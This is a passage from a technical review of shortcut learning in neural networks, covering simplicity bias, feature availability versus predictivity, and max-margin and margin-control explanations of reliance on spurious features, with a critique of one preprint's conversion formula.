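Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, claims that the kinds of imbalance are interchangeable under certain conditions, which would make much of this sorting unnecessary, and gives a formula for converting between them. With labels Y and attributes A coded as 0 or 1, Mehta defines the strength of a spurious correlation as α = P(A=1 | Y=1) − P(A=1 | Y=0). If the labels are equally common, a correlation of strength α should lower worst-group accuracy as much as an imbalance ratio r of about (1+α)/(1−α), where r is the ratio of the sizes of the two groups with A = 1.

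The formula follows from the definitions if the correlation is symmetric. Let q be the share of Y = 1 examples that have A = 1, and let 1 − q be the corresponding share of Y = 0 examples. Then α = 2q − 1, and with equally common labels

$$r=\frac{P(Y{=}1,A{=}1)}{P(Y{=}0,A{=}1)}=\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{(1+\alpha)/2}{(1-\alpha)/2}=\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In the spurious-correlation set above, q is 0.9, α is 0.8, and r is 1.8/0.2 = 9, which is 450 divided by 50. The formula restates the group counts of one dataset and does not show that a second dataset with a different fault has the same effect. Kim and colleagues prove the same identity in another form, that with balanced labels the correlation between attribute and label is twice the majority's share minus one. Without symmetry, the formula does not restate the group counts accurately. If the two shares are 0.5 and 0.1, the true ratio is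 5 and the formula gives 2.3.

An equal ratio also doesn't imply an equal effect. When the labels are unequally common, Mehta multiplies by P(Y=1)/P(Y=0). This gives the class-imbalance set a ratio of 9 as well, even though α is 0 there and the attribute is useless.

Mehta's general theorem has a similar gap. It measures bias by how much a model's predictions depend on the attribute once the label is fixed. It then bounds the difference in worst-group accuracy between two datasets by the difference in that measure. A model that ignores the attribute scores zero on both datasets, so the bound would require equal worst-group accuracy even if one dataset had sharp images and the other had blurred ones.

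The experiments do not fix this problem. One pairs a correlation of 0.95 with an imbalance of 10 to 1 and reports agreement, but by the formula, an α of 0.95 corresponds to 39 to 1. If 0.95 is instead the share of examples in which attribute and label agree, α is 0.9 and the ratio is 19 to 1. Mehta also counts two datasets as agreeing if their worst-group accuracies are within 3% of each other, yet three of the six pairs marked as agreeing differ by between 3.7% and 5.8%. The 3.7% difference is between CelebA and a dataset of incomes, but elsewhere in the paper Mehta reports worst-group accuracies of 47.2% and 71.2% for those two under ordinary training. The paper is a single-author preprint whose reference list credits *Change is Hard* and *Just Train Twice* to several people who did not write them, and its results deserve little weight.

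Even a correct conversion of group counts would omit how easily a model can learn each feature. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) took a network that had learned to classify gender and trained it further to recognise other attributes in CelebA, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men. They tested eleven attributes, each at its natural correlation with gender and again at 80%. The original training influenced this bias more when the correlation was stronger. It also influenced the bias more when gender was easier to learn than the attribute, so two datasets with the same α can leave a model with different amounts of bias.

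## Why models prefer some features to others

To test whether networks prefer some features to others, researchers train them on data in which two features have the same predictivity, meaning that both indicate the label equally reliably. If a network still relies on only one of them, the strength of that feature's correlation with the label cannot explain why.

### Equally predictive features

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran this test on drawings of squares, ellipses and triangles. The drawings varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, with three values for each. In the training set the four always changed together, so every image with label 1 might be a small red square at the same angle. The test set contained every combination. A network that classified by colour alone would score 100% on a test of colour and 33.3% on a test of size,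 shape or orientation.

In one study, researchers trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points: a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer were at chance on the other cues, while ResNet20 also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant cue.

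Scimeca and colleagues explain networks' preference for some cues over others by the cues' complexity. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on one cue at a time and measured how many parameters a network needed to reach a training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that most possible settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions. They cite an earlier result that the probability of a network encoding a function f is at most roughly $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a > 0 and b are constants. Solutions based on colour should therefore be far more common than solutions based on orientation, and training should usually end at a colour-based one.

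Some of their other evidence supports this. They took networks that relied on a single cue, perturbed the parameters and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had used colour went back to it even after large perturbations, and networks that had used another cue gradually moved to colour. But shape was more stable than size in this test, although the networks had preferred size. The bound is also derived for randomly chosen parameters, and training does not choose parameters at random.

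A network's internal activations contain some usable information about its input even before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this by freezing a network and training a linear classifier to read one feature from those activations. Their images showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In two untrained convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was more readable than shape, and shape was more readable than texture. In some cases the less readable feature was harder to read than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

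### When the less predictive feature wins

A feature can be readable from a network without affecting its output. Hermann and Lampinen measured this dependence in a second experiment, with a small network that took 32 binary inputs. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a feature that requires an XOR (true when exactly one of two conditions holds), which a linear layer cannot compute. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label in only 80% of examples, compared with 90% for the XOR feature.

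This made the network less accurate than it could have been. If the two features err independently, the best rule is to follow the XOR feature whenever they disagree, because the odds are 9 to 4 in its favour. A shortage of data does not fully explain the preference either, because the network learned the XOR feature from the same number of examples, 256, when the easy feature predicted little.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Their examples had 50 coordinates, each sufficient to determine the label. One was linear, with positive examples on one side of zero and negative examples on the other. Along each of the other 49, the two labels alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four thresholds to separate them. To measure the networks' reliance on a coordinate, the researchers broke its link with the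 label by replacing its values with values from other examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they did this to the linear coordinate but did not change when they did it to all 49 others. After they removed the linear coordinate, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using the bands.

They repeated the test with pictures, stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

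They then made the linear coordinate noisy, so that using it alone gave at most 95% accuracy, and paired it with seven-band coordinates that could give 100%. The networks scored about 95% on new data and fell to 50% when the noisy coordinate no longer predicted the label. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not improve these results. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that the networks memorised most of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the bands that would have classified them.

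Networks sometimes use the harder feature as well. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) describes a variant in which the photograph determines the label and each digit appears with two kinds of photograph. The digit 1, for example, appears only with cars and cats, so it narrows four labels down to two, and the network needs the photograph to choose between them. When Du tested new combinations, the network labelled 99.7% of images containing a 1 as either a car or a cat, and it labelled photographs of dogs with a 1 as cats 99% of the time. So the network had learned to tell animals from vehicles, but it used this only to choose between the two labels that had appeared with the digit in training. One difference from the noisy-coordinate experiment is that a rule based on the digit alone would be wrong half the time, whereas the noisy coordinate was wrong only 5% of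 the time.

All of these datasets are artificial, partly because researchers had no general definition of a feature (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*). Mathematical proofs cover simpler networks. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely on a linear feature over a three-band one. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, extend the theory to data that no straight boundary can separate, if training starts from very small weights. They show that the units with the most influence on the output cluster around a few directions, and adding more units does not increase the number of directions.

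### Separating predictivity from availability

These experiments measure how easy a feature is to learn in different ways, such as by the number of parameters it requires or the number of pieces in its boundary. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made this ease, or availability, a property of the data that they could adjust independently of how well the feature predicts the label.

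Each of their examples has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. The numbers come from a normal distribution that depends on the label:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s\\ z_c\end{bmatrix}\Big|\,y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s\\ y\mu_c\end{bmatrix},\begin{bmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\ \sigma_{sc}&1\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

Both numbers tend to have the same sign as the label, and $\sigma_{sc}$ is the correlation between them within each label. The predictivity ρ of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label's. ρ depends only on the mean μ. A mean of 1.28 gives a ρ of 0.90, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

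The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors, and Hermann and colleagues call the α values amplification. Raising $\alpha_s$ spreads the shortcut over a wider range of values without making it better at predicting the label. This represents features that are strong or repeated, such as a background that fills most of a picture. Their other way of changing availability is nesting, which passes a feature through the layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input. The more layers, the more computation it takes to recover the feature.

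Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because it does carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the reliance of an ideal classifier from the reliance of the trained model:

$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

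The sums run over n = 900 test points on an even grid of shortcut and core values. $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer, coded 1 or 0. Reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature.

In the main experiments, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the correlation is 0.6. If the shortcut's predictivity is also 0.90, the ideal classifier weighs the two equally and its reliance is 0. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight, and its reliance is about −0.67. A positive bias therefore means that the model uses the shortcut more than the ideal classifier does, but not necessarily more than it uses the core feature. In the second case, a model with a bias of 0.5 would still follow the core feature more than the shortcut.

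Hermann and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 examples for each setting and averaged the results over ten runs. When the core and shortcut features were equally predictive, the network preferred the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network preferred it even though it was less predictive. They then fixed the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature, and found that deeper networks had a larger bias toward the shortcut.

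Activation functions, the operations that a network applies between its layers, also affected the bias. Networks with nonlinear activations had a larger bias than linear networks trained on the same data, which stayed close to the ideal classifier. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to cause a bias. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also produced one.

The effect also appeared in simple images, where the colour of a circle encoded the shortcut value and the colour of a square encoded the core value. ResNet18, a convolutional network, relied more on the circle when it was larger. With the circle four times the size of the square, the network over-relied on the circle even when the square was more predictive.

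### Why linear networks differ

Hermann and colleagues use a theory of very wide networks to explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. This similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's architecture.

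In a linear network, the similarity of two inputs is their dot product. The analysis assumes that the examples of each label form a small cluster, with the two clusters on opposite sides of zero. The kernel can then capture only one pattern, an input's position along the line through both clusters. Amplifying a feature in the theory's prediction formula multiplies this pattern by a constant, which leaves the balance between the features unchanged.

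With ReLU, a common nonlinear activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the kernel gains a second pattern, which has the same value for an input and its mirror image. Amplification changes the two patterns by different amounts, which changes their mixture, so the result depends on which feature was amplified. Hermann and colleagues prove that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger α × μ, its amplification times its mean. If the features are equally predictive, this is always the more amplified one. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the formula implies that the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's.

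The theorem shows the direction of the preference but little about its size. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative. The proof also replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

The assumption of tight clusters matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks on data whose clusters are spread out and unequal in size. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster k has magnitude

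$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m_k}{v+\pi_k m_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ is its distance from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters are both at distance 1, with shares of 45% and 5%. If v is 0, both weights are 1 and the sizes make no difference. If v is 0.1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the feature that marks the large cluster has far more influence.

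Linear networks can therefore rely on a majority's feature. This does not contradict Hermann and colleagues, who measured reliance beyond what an ideal classifier would show. The formula describes the best linear fit to the data in squared error, so the reliance here comes from the imbalance in the data and the limits of a linear function. Lim and colleagues also estimated predictivity and availability on real images and found that shortcut features were less predictive than core features but more available.

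### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues also tested their account on Waterbirds. They sampled new training sets of 1,200 images in which the type of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. They trained ResNet18 from random weights and tested it both on images where bird and background agreed and on images where they disagreed.

As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose sharply on the first kind of image and fell sharply on the second. An ideal classifier's accuracy changed far less. Suppose the background has a predictivity of 0.95 and the two cues err independently. When they disagree, the bird gives odds of 99 to 1 for one label and the background gives 19 to 1 for the other, so a classifier that can identify both should still follow the bird. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available to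 the network than the bird. They found the same pattern in CelebA when the label was "attractive" and the other feature was whether the person was smiling.

However, the gap between the network and the ideal classifier may overstate the preference. The ideal calculation assumes the type of bird is known, but a network trained from scratch on 1,200 images will often be unable to identify it reliably, and the background helps in those cases. Part of the gap could therefore come from having too few images to learn to distinguish the birds.

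Another experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the background's availability while holding its predictivity fixed. Removing patches of the background or turning it grey made the network more accurate on images where the bird and background did not match. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also increased the network's reliance on the bird. Enlarging the bird had the same effect, though a larger bird is also easier to recognise.

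### What is easy depends on the model

Hermann and colleagues repeated these manipulations on a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They froze its weights and trained only a new output layer. The same background changes still affected the network's predictions, but pretraining made it less dependent on the background overall.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of pretraining might be. The researchers laid a texture over photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten object classes, and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. They trained a simple classifier on fixed inputs, mostly features from pretrained networks, including DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP, which learned from images paired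 with text. They also trained two convolutional networks end to end. The table shows how often each model predicted the object's class and how often it predicted the texture's class when the two conflicted.

| Texture matches object in training | Fixed features: object / texture | End-to-end training: object / texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% / 4.9% | 30.5% / 6.8% |
| 50% | 50.8% / 18.3% | 15.4% / 55.8% |
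| 75% | 44.9% / 29.3% | 8.8% / 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% / 85.5% | 0% / 100% |

At a match rate of 75%, the texture is equally predictive in both versions, but the networks trained end to end chose it two and a half times as often as the fixed-feature models did. The most likely reason is that pretrained features make the object easier to recognise. Even when the texture was uninformative, the end-to-end networks identified the object in only 30.5% of the conflicting images. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the two versions use different networks and the fixed-feature average includes raw pixels. Pretraining did little to reduce reliance on the texture when it predicted every label.

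A model's architecture also affects which features it prefers. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained two small networks on textured digits, first on data where the texture always matched the digit, then for one more pass on data where it usually did. When digit and texture conflicted, the convolutional network identified the digit 3.2% of the time, compared with 48.0% for a network based on attention, the mechanism used in transformers. Training settings can matter too. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares three architectures on four image datasets with planted shortcuts and reports that higher learning rates increased reliance on the shortcuts.

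Researchers have revised the well-known claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture to shape. The claim came from a 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks more often named the object that supplied the texture, while people more often went by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppresses one feature at a time and measures how much recognition performance remains. A score near 1 means that suppressing the feature did little harm.

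| | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.763 | 0.979 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 0.276 | 0.795 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.618 | 0.867 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.758 | 0.949 |

The standard ResNet50 depends most on local shape, meaning small details of form. Modern training methods greatly reduce this dependence without changing the architecture. CLIP, which learned to match images with text, comes closest to the human scores.

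The two tests can disagree because they measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a cue-conflict test shows which cue a model follows when cues conflict, but not how much its ordinary recognition depends on each. Results can also depend on how researchers construct the conflict. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the standard conflict test finds no clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP models, while a redesigned benchmark consistently finds one. A claim that a pretrained model "prefers" a feature therefore needs to specify the test.

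### Unequal accuracy in balanced data

A model can also be less accurate on one group because that group is harder to learn, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied groups of equal size in which group and label were unrelated. They trained a separate model on each group and called the difference in accuracy the estimated disparity. They then trained one model on both groups and called the difference in its accuracy between them the observed disparity. The amplification factor k is the observed disparity divided by the estimated one. For example, if separate models score 95% and 85% and a joint model scores 94% and 80%, k is 14/10, or 1.4.

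Bell and Sagun built their first task from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group. They merged the two groups into one task with two labels. A ResNet-18 eventually classified every training image correctly, but on new images it remained less accurate on the hard group, and the gap was larger than the one between models trained on each group separately.

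Across 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, an older and much smaller network. The ResNet-18 result is not far above 1 given its uncertainty, and LeNet may have shown no amplification because it did poorly on everything. Making ResNet-18 wider lowered k almost to 1, while stopping its training early raised it.

How hard a group is also depends on the model. Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of CIFAR-100 classes by difficulty for a range of models, and the rankings correlated but differed considerably. The distance between two classes' average images, a measure based only on the images, explained about 6% of the variation in difficulty. Inspecting a dataset before training may therefore not reveal which group a model will do badly on.

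Bell and Sagun found the same problem with photographs of people. They used FairFace, which labels faces by age and by race as annotators perceived it. They made the racial groups equal in size, gave them the same distribution of ages and trained a ResNet-18 to predict age. The model was least accurate on faces labelled as Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap in accuracy was larger than the gap between models trained on each group separately. For faces labelled as white, training on all the groups together made the gaps smaller.

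Data balanced in this way can still have faults. Some groups might have blurrier photographs or less accurate age labels, and either could produce a gap even between separately trained models. These faults are a less natural explanation for the additional gap under joint training, because both comparisons use the same images.

The groups started out equal in size. Adding images of Black faces until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others narrowed its gap with every other group. Sampling the group's existing images twice as often also helped, but less. Therefore, even when changing the data reduces a failure, this does not prove that unequal group sizes caused it.

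## How the final decision boundary comes to use the spurious feature

A classifier can come to rely on the background even when the core feature is just as simple and determines every label, so simplicity bias cannot explain every shortcut. Researchers have studied this case mostly in linear classifiers, because they can calculate which solution training will reach.

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results to get an output f(x), and predicts the label from the sign of f(x). If the labels y are +1 and −1, an example's margin is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the distance from the decision boundary. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so margins are meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm ‖w‖ (the square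 root of the sum of the squared weights) that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

When a straight boundary can separate the labels, the usual log loss keeps falling as margins grow, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) notes that this connection extends to neural networks in a more complicated form. *Position* (2026) describes a sign of it in deep networks, whose margins, relative to the size of the weights, keep growing after the training error reaches zero.

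### Four points without a shortcut

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduce the problem to two numbers per example. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. This produces only four distinct points, much like cows and camels on grass and sand. With weights $w_c$ on the core feature and $w_s$ on the spurious one, the margins are

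- majority: $w_c + w_s$
- minority: $w_c - w_s$

A positive $w_s$ raises the majority's margin and lowers the minority's by the same amount. The classifier then needs a core weight of $1 + w_s$ to keep the minority's margin at 1, so both weights are larger than necessary. The smallest-norm solution is $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, so the max-margin classifier does not use the spurious feature.

The correlation p has no effect on this result while it is below 1. Only the smallest margin matters, so one minority example constrains the classifier as much as a thousand would. If p reaches 1, the minority examples no longer impose a constraint, and the smallest-norm solution becomes $w_c = w_s = 1/2$, with a norm of 0.71 instead of 1. Removing the last minority example would therefore raise the spurious feature's share of the output from zero to half.

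On more realistic data, reliance on the spurious feature rises gradually. Nagarajan and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was among the first five or the last five, and passed them through a random layer that produced enough features for a straight boundary to separate the labels. They added one number representing a background colour and reversed its correlation with the label at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose from 0.5 to 1.

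The task was designed to exclude the usual explanations for reliance on the spurious feature. The core features determined every label, unlike in the TabPFN simulation, where the core measurement was noisy. Both features also suited a linear classifier. The reliance must therefore come from something that the four points lack.

### Why a larger majority favours the shortcut

The explanation also requires some examples to be harder to classify than others. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to the core features of increasingly large sets of digits, the norm of the weights grew. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases, but they do not prove that it must. Fitting a small minority group then takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset, a difference they call a geometric skew.

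Suppose an ordinary bird has a core value of 3 times its label, and a hard one, perhaps half hidden, has a core value equal to its label. The majority group contains both kinds, but the minority group is so small that it contains only ordinary birds. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 for the hard birds to reach a margin of 1. With $w_c = w_s = 1/2$, the hard majority birds have a margin of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the ordinary minority birds have a margin of 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. These weights meet every margin requirement with a norm of 0.71 instead of 1, so the max-margin classifier uses the background.

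A new hard bird on the wrong background scores 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which is on the decision boundary, and a slightly harder one falls on the wrong side. A single hard minority bird in the training set would have prevented this, because the solution with the smallest weights would again be $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. The error therefore has both of the causes this report describes, since the training data lacked hard minority birds and training favoured small weights over a rule that used the bird alone and fit the training data equally well.

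Nagarajan and colleagues turn this comparison of weight norms into a bound. Let $w_{all}$ be the smallest weights on the core features that give every example a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{min}$ be the smallest that do so for the minority. A classifier can fit the data by using $w_{all}$, or by setting the spurious weight to 1, which gives the majority a margin of 1 and leaves the minority at −1. In the second case, the core features must add 2 to each minority example's margin without lowering any majority example's margin, which takes core weights with a norm of about $2\|w_{min}\|$. The norm of the combined weights is then $\sqrt{1+4\|w_{min}\|^2}$. If $\|w_{all}\|$ is 10 and $\|w_{min}\|$ is 2, the combined weights have a norm of about 4.1, compared with 10 for the core features alone.

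Their theorem, in its simplified form, puts the spurious weight of the max-margin classifier between two limits:

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_s\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1,\qquad r=\frac{\|w_{min}\|}{\|w_{all}\|}$$

The minority examples set the upper limit on the spurious weight $w_s$. This weight lowers their margin by $w_s$, so the core features must supply a margin of $1+w_s$, which requires a norm of at least $(1+w_s)\|w_{min}\|$. The classifier's total norm cannot exceed $\|w_{all}\|$, since it could use the core features alone with that norm.

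As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1. Reversing the background then changes a margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. As the minority becomes as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r approaches 1 and the upper limit falls to 0. In between, the limits are loose, allowing any value from 0 to 3 at r = 0.25. The proof supports a tighter lower limit, close to 1 − 2r when $\|w_{all}\|$ is large, or about 0.5 here. Nagarajan and colleagues say they meant the bound to illustrate the effect, not measure it.

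They also found failures in ResNets that they explain in the same way. In one experiment, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of label. Accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more when every test photograph was greenish. They attribute this drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. A dataset that seems to have only an attribute imbalance can therefore also contain a spurious correlation that counting labels and attributes would miss.

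The proofs for nonlinear networks cover narrower cases. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a two-layer ReLU network has to learn an XOR while a linear spurious feature also correlates with the label. The spurious feature competes with the XOR and eventually suppresses it. The main theorem shows that the spurious feature always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The four-point example also requires this condition.

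### Fitting the minority with noise

A classifier can put positive weight on the spurious feature and still score 100% on test data, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show with an example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They therefore looked for conditions under which the shortcut outweighs the core feature, and found that irrelevant inputs play a large part.

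In their data model, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The spurious feature z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The classifier receives d numbers:

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0, I_{d-2})$$

The second number is the label itself, so a rule that uses only this number is always correct. The factor B enlarges the spurious feature, which makes it more available but not more predictive. The remaining d − 2 numbers, δ, are random noise.

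Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on n = 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, and tested it on data with ρ = 0.1. The classifier labeled every training example correctly, and its training loss fell to about one billionth. Its overall test accuracy was below 40%, with about 90% accuracy on examples where the label and spurious feature agreed and about 30% where they disagreed.

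The classifier had fitted the minority examples by memorising their noise. With 298 noise values, each example has a nearly unique pattern. The dot product of a pattern with itself is about 298, while its dot product with another example's pattern is typically around 17 in size, positive or negative. Weights built from the minority examples' noise therefore raise those examples' margins far more than they change other examples' margins. These weights don't help with new minority examples, whose noise is different, so the enlarged spurious feature determines the prediction.

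Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature when the number of minority examples k is below n/10, d is at least a constant times k·log(3n), and B is large enough. Specifically, $B w_z > w_y$, where $w_z$ and $w_y$ are the weights on the first two inputs. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%, because their margins vary around $w_y - B w_z$, which is negative.

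The run described above may fall outside these conditions. It had about 100 minority examples, so k·log(3n) is around 800, well above d = 300. A rough calculation also suggests that the max-margin classifier for this run would rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut. Moving 100 examples from a margin of −1 to +1 with 298 noise values takes a squared norm of about 4 × 100/(298 − 100) ≈ 2, while the core feature fits all the data with a squared norm of 1. With 10 minority examples, the noise would need a squared norm of only about 0.14, and the classifier would rely mainly on the shortcut. The theorem is sound evidence that the max-margin classifier relies on the shortcut when minority examples are scarce, but the run's result probably also reflects training that was still far from its limit. Gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction very slowly, so early reliance on the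 spurious feature can affect the classifier for a long time.

### Making the margins equal

Max-margin training requires every margin to reach a minimum but lets margins differ above it. Puli and colleagues propose aiming for the same margin on every example. In their data model, a linear rule that uses only the core feature can do this because that feature always equals the label. They prove that no other linear rule can when there are more examples than input features. A rule that uses the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority examples, and the noise cannot cancel that difference exactly on all 1,000 examples.

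They designed several losses, under the name MARG-CTRL, that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. One of them, which other researchers had introduced earlier as spectral decoupling (SD), adds a penalty on the squared output:

$$\ell = \log\!\left(1+e^{-y f(x)}\right)+\lambda f(x)^2$$

Another, σ-stitch, follows the log loss up to a chosen margin and then rises again. None of these losses requires group labels during training. Puli and colleagues compared them with ERM and *Just Train Twice*, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, first when they used group labels on held-out data to choose the settings, and then when they had no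 group labels at all.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% / 69.1% | 72.8% / 57.5% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% / 71.7% | 75.2% / 53.3% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| SD | 80.5% / 78.7% | 81.4% / 70.3% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 75.9% / 74.5% | 81.1% / 76.7% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

Each average comes from only two runs, and the first ERM figure for CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The improvement over ERM is still consistent across datasets, but much of the problem remains. Group DRO, which does use group labels in training, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, although the comparison is inexact because the set-ups differ.

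Ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. In the best run, both groups ended with a loss of about 0.4, and Puli and colleagues suggest that unstable training had kept the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also connects large learning rates with robustness, but it analyzes the gradients from misclassified minority examples. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* reported the opposite effect of learning rates on its planted shortcuts, so large learning rates do not always help.

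Larger margins do not always come with more reliance on the spurious feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes a test on digits with a small coloured patch in the corner, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. A two-layer network trained with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each parameter, generally had larger margins than one trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. It also relied more on the digit when the colours were switched. This shows that the raw size of a network's margins is a poor guide to its reliance on the spurious feature, but it doesn't refute the max-margin account, which concerns margins relative to the size of the weights.

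### Shortcuts that survive margin control

Lim and colleagues argue that maximising margins is not the only major cause. They examine what happens to a linear network when the SD penalty becomes very strong. The outputs shrink towards zero, where the log loss is almost a straight line with slope −y/2. Writing the penalty as λf²/2, the total loss is then, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{y f}{2}+\frac{\lambda f^2}{2}\;=\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(f-\frac{y}{2\lambda}\right)^2-\frac{1}{8\lambda}$$

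This is the squared error for a target of y/(2λ). Strong margin control therefore gives the same decision boundary as ordinary least squares, with smaller outputs. A classifier trained this way relies on the shortcut if least squares does.

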